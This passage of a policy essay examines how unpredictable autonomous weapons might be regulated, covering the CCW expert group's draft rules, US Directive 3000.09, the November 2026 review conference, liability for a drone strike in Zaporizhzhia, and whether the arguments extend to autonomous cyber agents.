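The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people even in places without civilians, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a serious risk of attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. This argument is separate from unpredictability, since a drone that attacks every person in an area, including those soldiers, may do exactly what its operator expects.

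### Banning a class of weapon or testing each use

Even if the first three premises are true of some autonomous weapons, banning a whole class may not be the best response. A rule could instead require the user to show that a weapon's effects are predictable enough for each use.

Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) would prohibit using such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The same drone could therefore be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town. Under the draft, states would also have to limit the weapon's targets, area, duration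 and number of attacks, and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human involvement, including by learning during the mission.

The same draft says states shall not make or acquire autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. On its own, this rule would exclude very few weapons, because even an erratic one might be lawful to use in a sufficiently empty area.

The December draft did not use the word "predictability". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at consultations in January 2026 asked to restore earlier language on it, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. By July the draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the ICRC noted with approval.

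The United States already reviews weapons case by case. Its latest public policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or request input from its operator. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

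The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but people often misread its phrase about human judgement. A Pentagon official, for example, told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The person can only make that decision well if they can predict what the weapon will do.

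The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for a case-by-case rule, because reviewers would have less evidence.

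Supporters of a ban reasonably object that, under a case-by-case approach, the armed forces that want a weapon also test it, usually in secret. A commander under pressure may accept weak evidence, and outsiders who investigate a strike afterwards may never learn what the commander knew. A ban on a whole class of weapons can be easier to enforce. An inspector can recognise an anti-personnel mine, for instance, without knowing what the soldier who buried it expected to happen.

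However, nobody can recognise an unpredictable weapon by looking at it, because predictability also depends on the user and the surroundings. A ban on "unpredictable weapons" would therefore have to be applied case by case. Governments that want a clearer rule have to base it on something else, such as whether a weapon targets people or searches for longer than a fixed time. Even these rules are hard to enforce, since engineers could retrain a drone that recognises lorries to recognise people. The objection to the fourth step therefore defeats a ban defined by unpredictability alone, but it does not rule out bans on particular uses that are hard to foresee.

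### Existing law and the November 2026 conference

Some governments think existing law is sufficient. Russia argued at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions, as JURIST reported. They have a point, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever technology an army uses. But it does not specify how much testing is enough, or how long a weapon may search before its operator's knowledge is out of date. Most governments at the conference held that the law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

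The expert group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The review conference then had to decide whether to turn this work into a treaty, and any one of the convention's 128 parties could block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were discussing a text under which states would negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

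The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to pursue it elsewhere.

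The existing rules on indiscriminate attacks still apply, so the decision did not make unpredictable weapons lawful. It left each government to judge how much those rules require the user of an autonomous weapon to foresee.

### Who is responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station, reportedly after choosing its exact target without a pilot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, so he expects that a commander will probably escape prosecution if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

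Unpredictability matters less in the petrol station attack than this argument suggests. If the Ukrainian account is right, people sent an explosive drone to a particular petrol station in a city. A petrol station is a civilian object unless armed forces are using it or it has some other military role, so without good evidence of that, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off. Even if the station was a lawful target, the operators had to consider the people likely to be near it. Like an artillery officer shelling the station, they could not have known which of those people would die.

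Convicting anyone would still be difficult. Prosecutors would have to find out who launched the drone and what they knew. The tribunal that tried Galić accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires at least awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Russia's own responsibility does not depend on a conviction, because the 1977 protocol makes a state responsible for what members of its armed forces do.

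The ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Propane tanks at a petrol station are not, so under this rule an autonomous weapon could not lawfully have attacked them, whatever its operators foresaw. The ICRC complained in August that the experts' draft had dropped the restriction.

A less reckless attack is harder to judge. Suppose an army has tested a drone thoroughly against tanks and sends it to an area that civilians have left. A farmer returns unexpectedly, and the drone mistakes his tarpaulin-covered tractor for a tank and kills him. The operators took reasonable care, and the developers had no reason to expect the error.

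It would be unjust to convict the operators of murder, but someone may still be responsible. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and the GGE on LAWS draft likewise rules out transferring it to machines. Wood's comparison helps because it moves attention from the particular death to the decision to deploy the weapon. In many countries, the owner of a dog must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A state could similarly compensate the farmer's family without proof that an operator was at fault.

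Castellanos-Jankiewicz would also make companies liable, which the experts' final report does not do. Liability could give developers a reason to look for dangerous errors before an army finds them in use. Compensation alone may do little to change the behaviour of a government that treats it as a normal cost of war.

### Whether the argument extends to cyber systems

The Geneva talks centre on physical weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, and it includes systems used only to damage objects. This description might cover a worm built to wreck machinery, but the restrictions on area and targets fit drones much better. Directive 3000.09 still excludes cyberspace capabilities. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would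 cover the programs used to carry out a missile strike, but not necessarily those that break into a network.

The first premise is harder to apply to cyber systems, because the law of war governs only armed conflict and many cyber operations take place in peacetime. Even in war, its main protections for civilians apply to "attacks", and governments disagree about whether deleting data or disabling a computer counts as one. The moral version of the premise avoids both problems, because someone who releases a program that may shut down a hospital should have some idea of how likely that is, whether or not there is a war.

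The second and third premises are often stronger for cyber systems than for drones, because distance, fuel and ammunition do not limit cyber systems. But the harm from a cyber system's error is often lost data and working time, which a victim with good backups can partly recover.

A ban on cyber agents would be harder to enforce than one on drones. Inspectors cannot count copies of a program, and an agent that finds weaknesses for an attacker can also find them for a defender. A treaty on weapons might not have covered the break-ins of 2026, because the agents belonged to civilian companies that were testing them. States also could not simply copy the ICRC's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, because armies and hospitals often use the same software and rent space in the same data centres.

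A rule about use would be easier to extend to cyber systems. It would forbid anyone to release an autonomous cyber system without good grounds for setting an upper limit on the harm it could do. NotPetya would have failed that test. Stuxnet might have passed it for physical damage, because its targeting conditions were narrow, but not for the clean-up or the retaliation.
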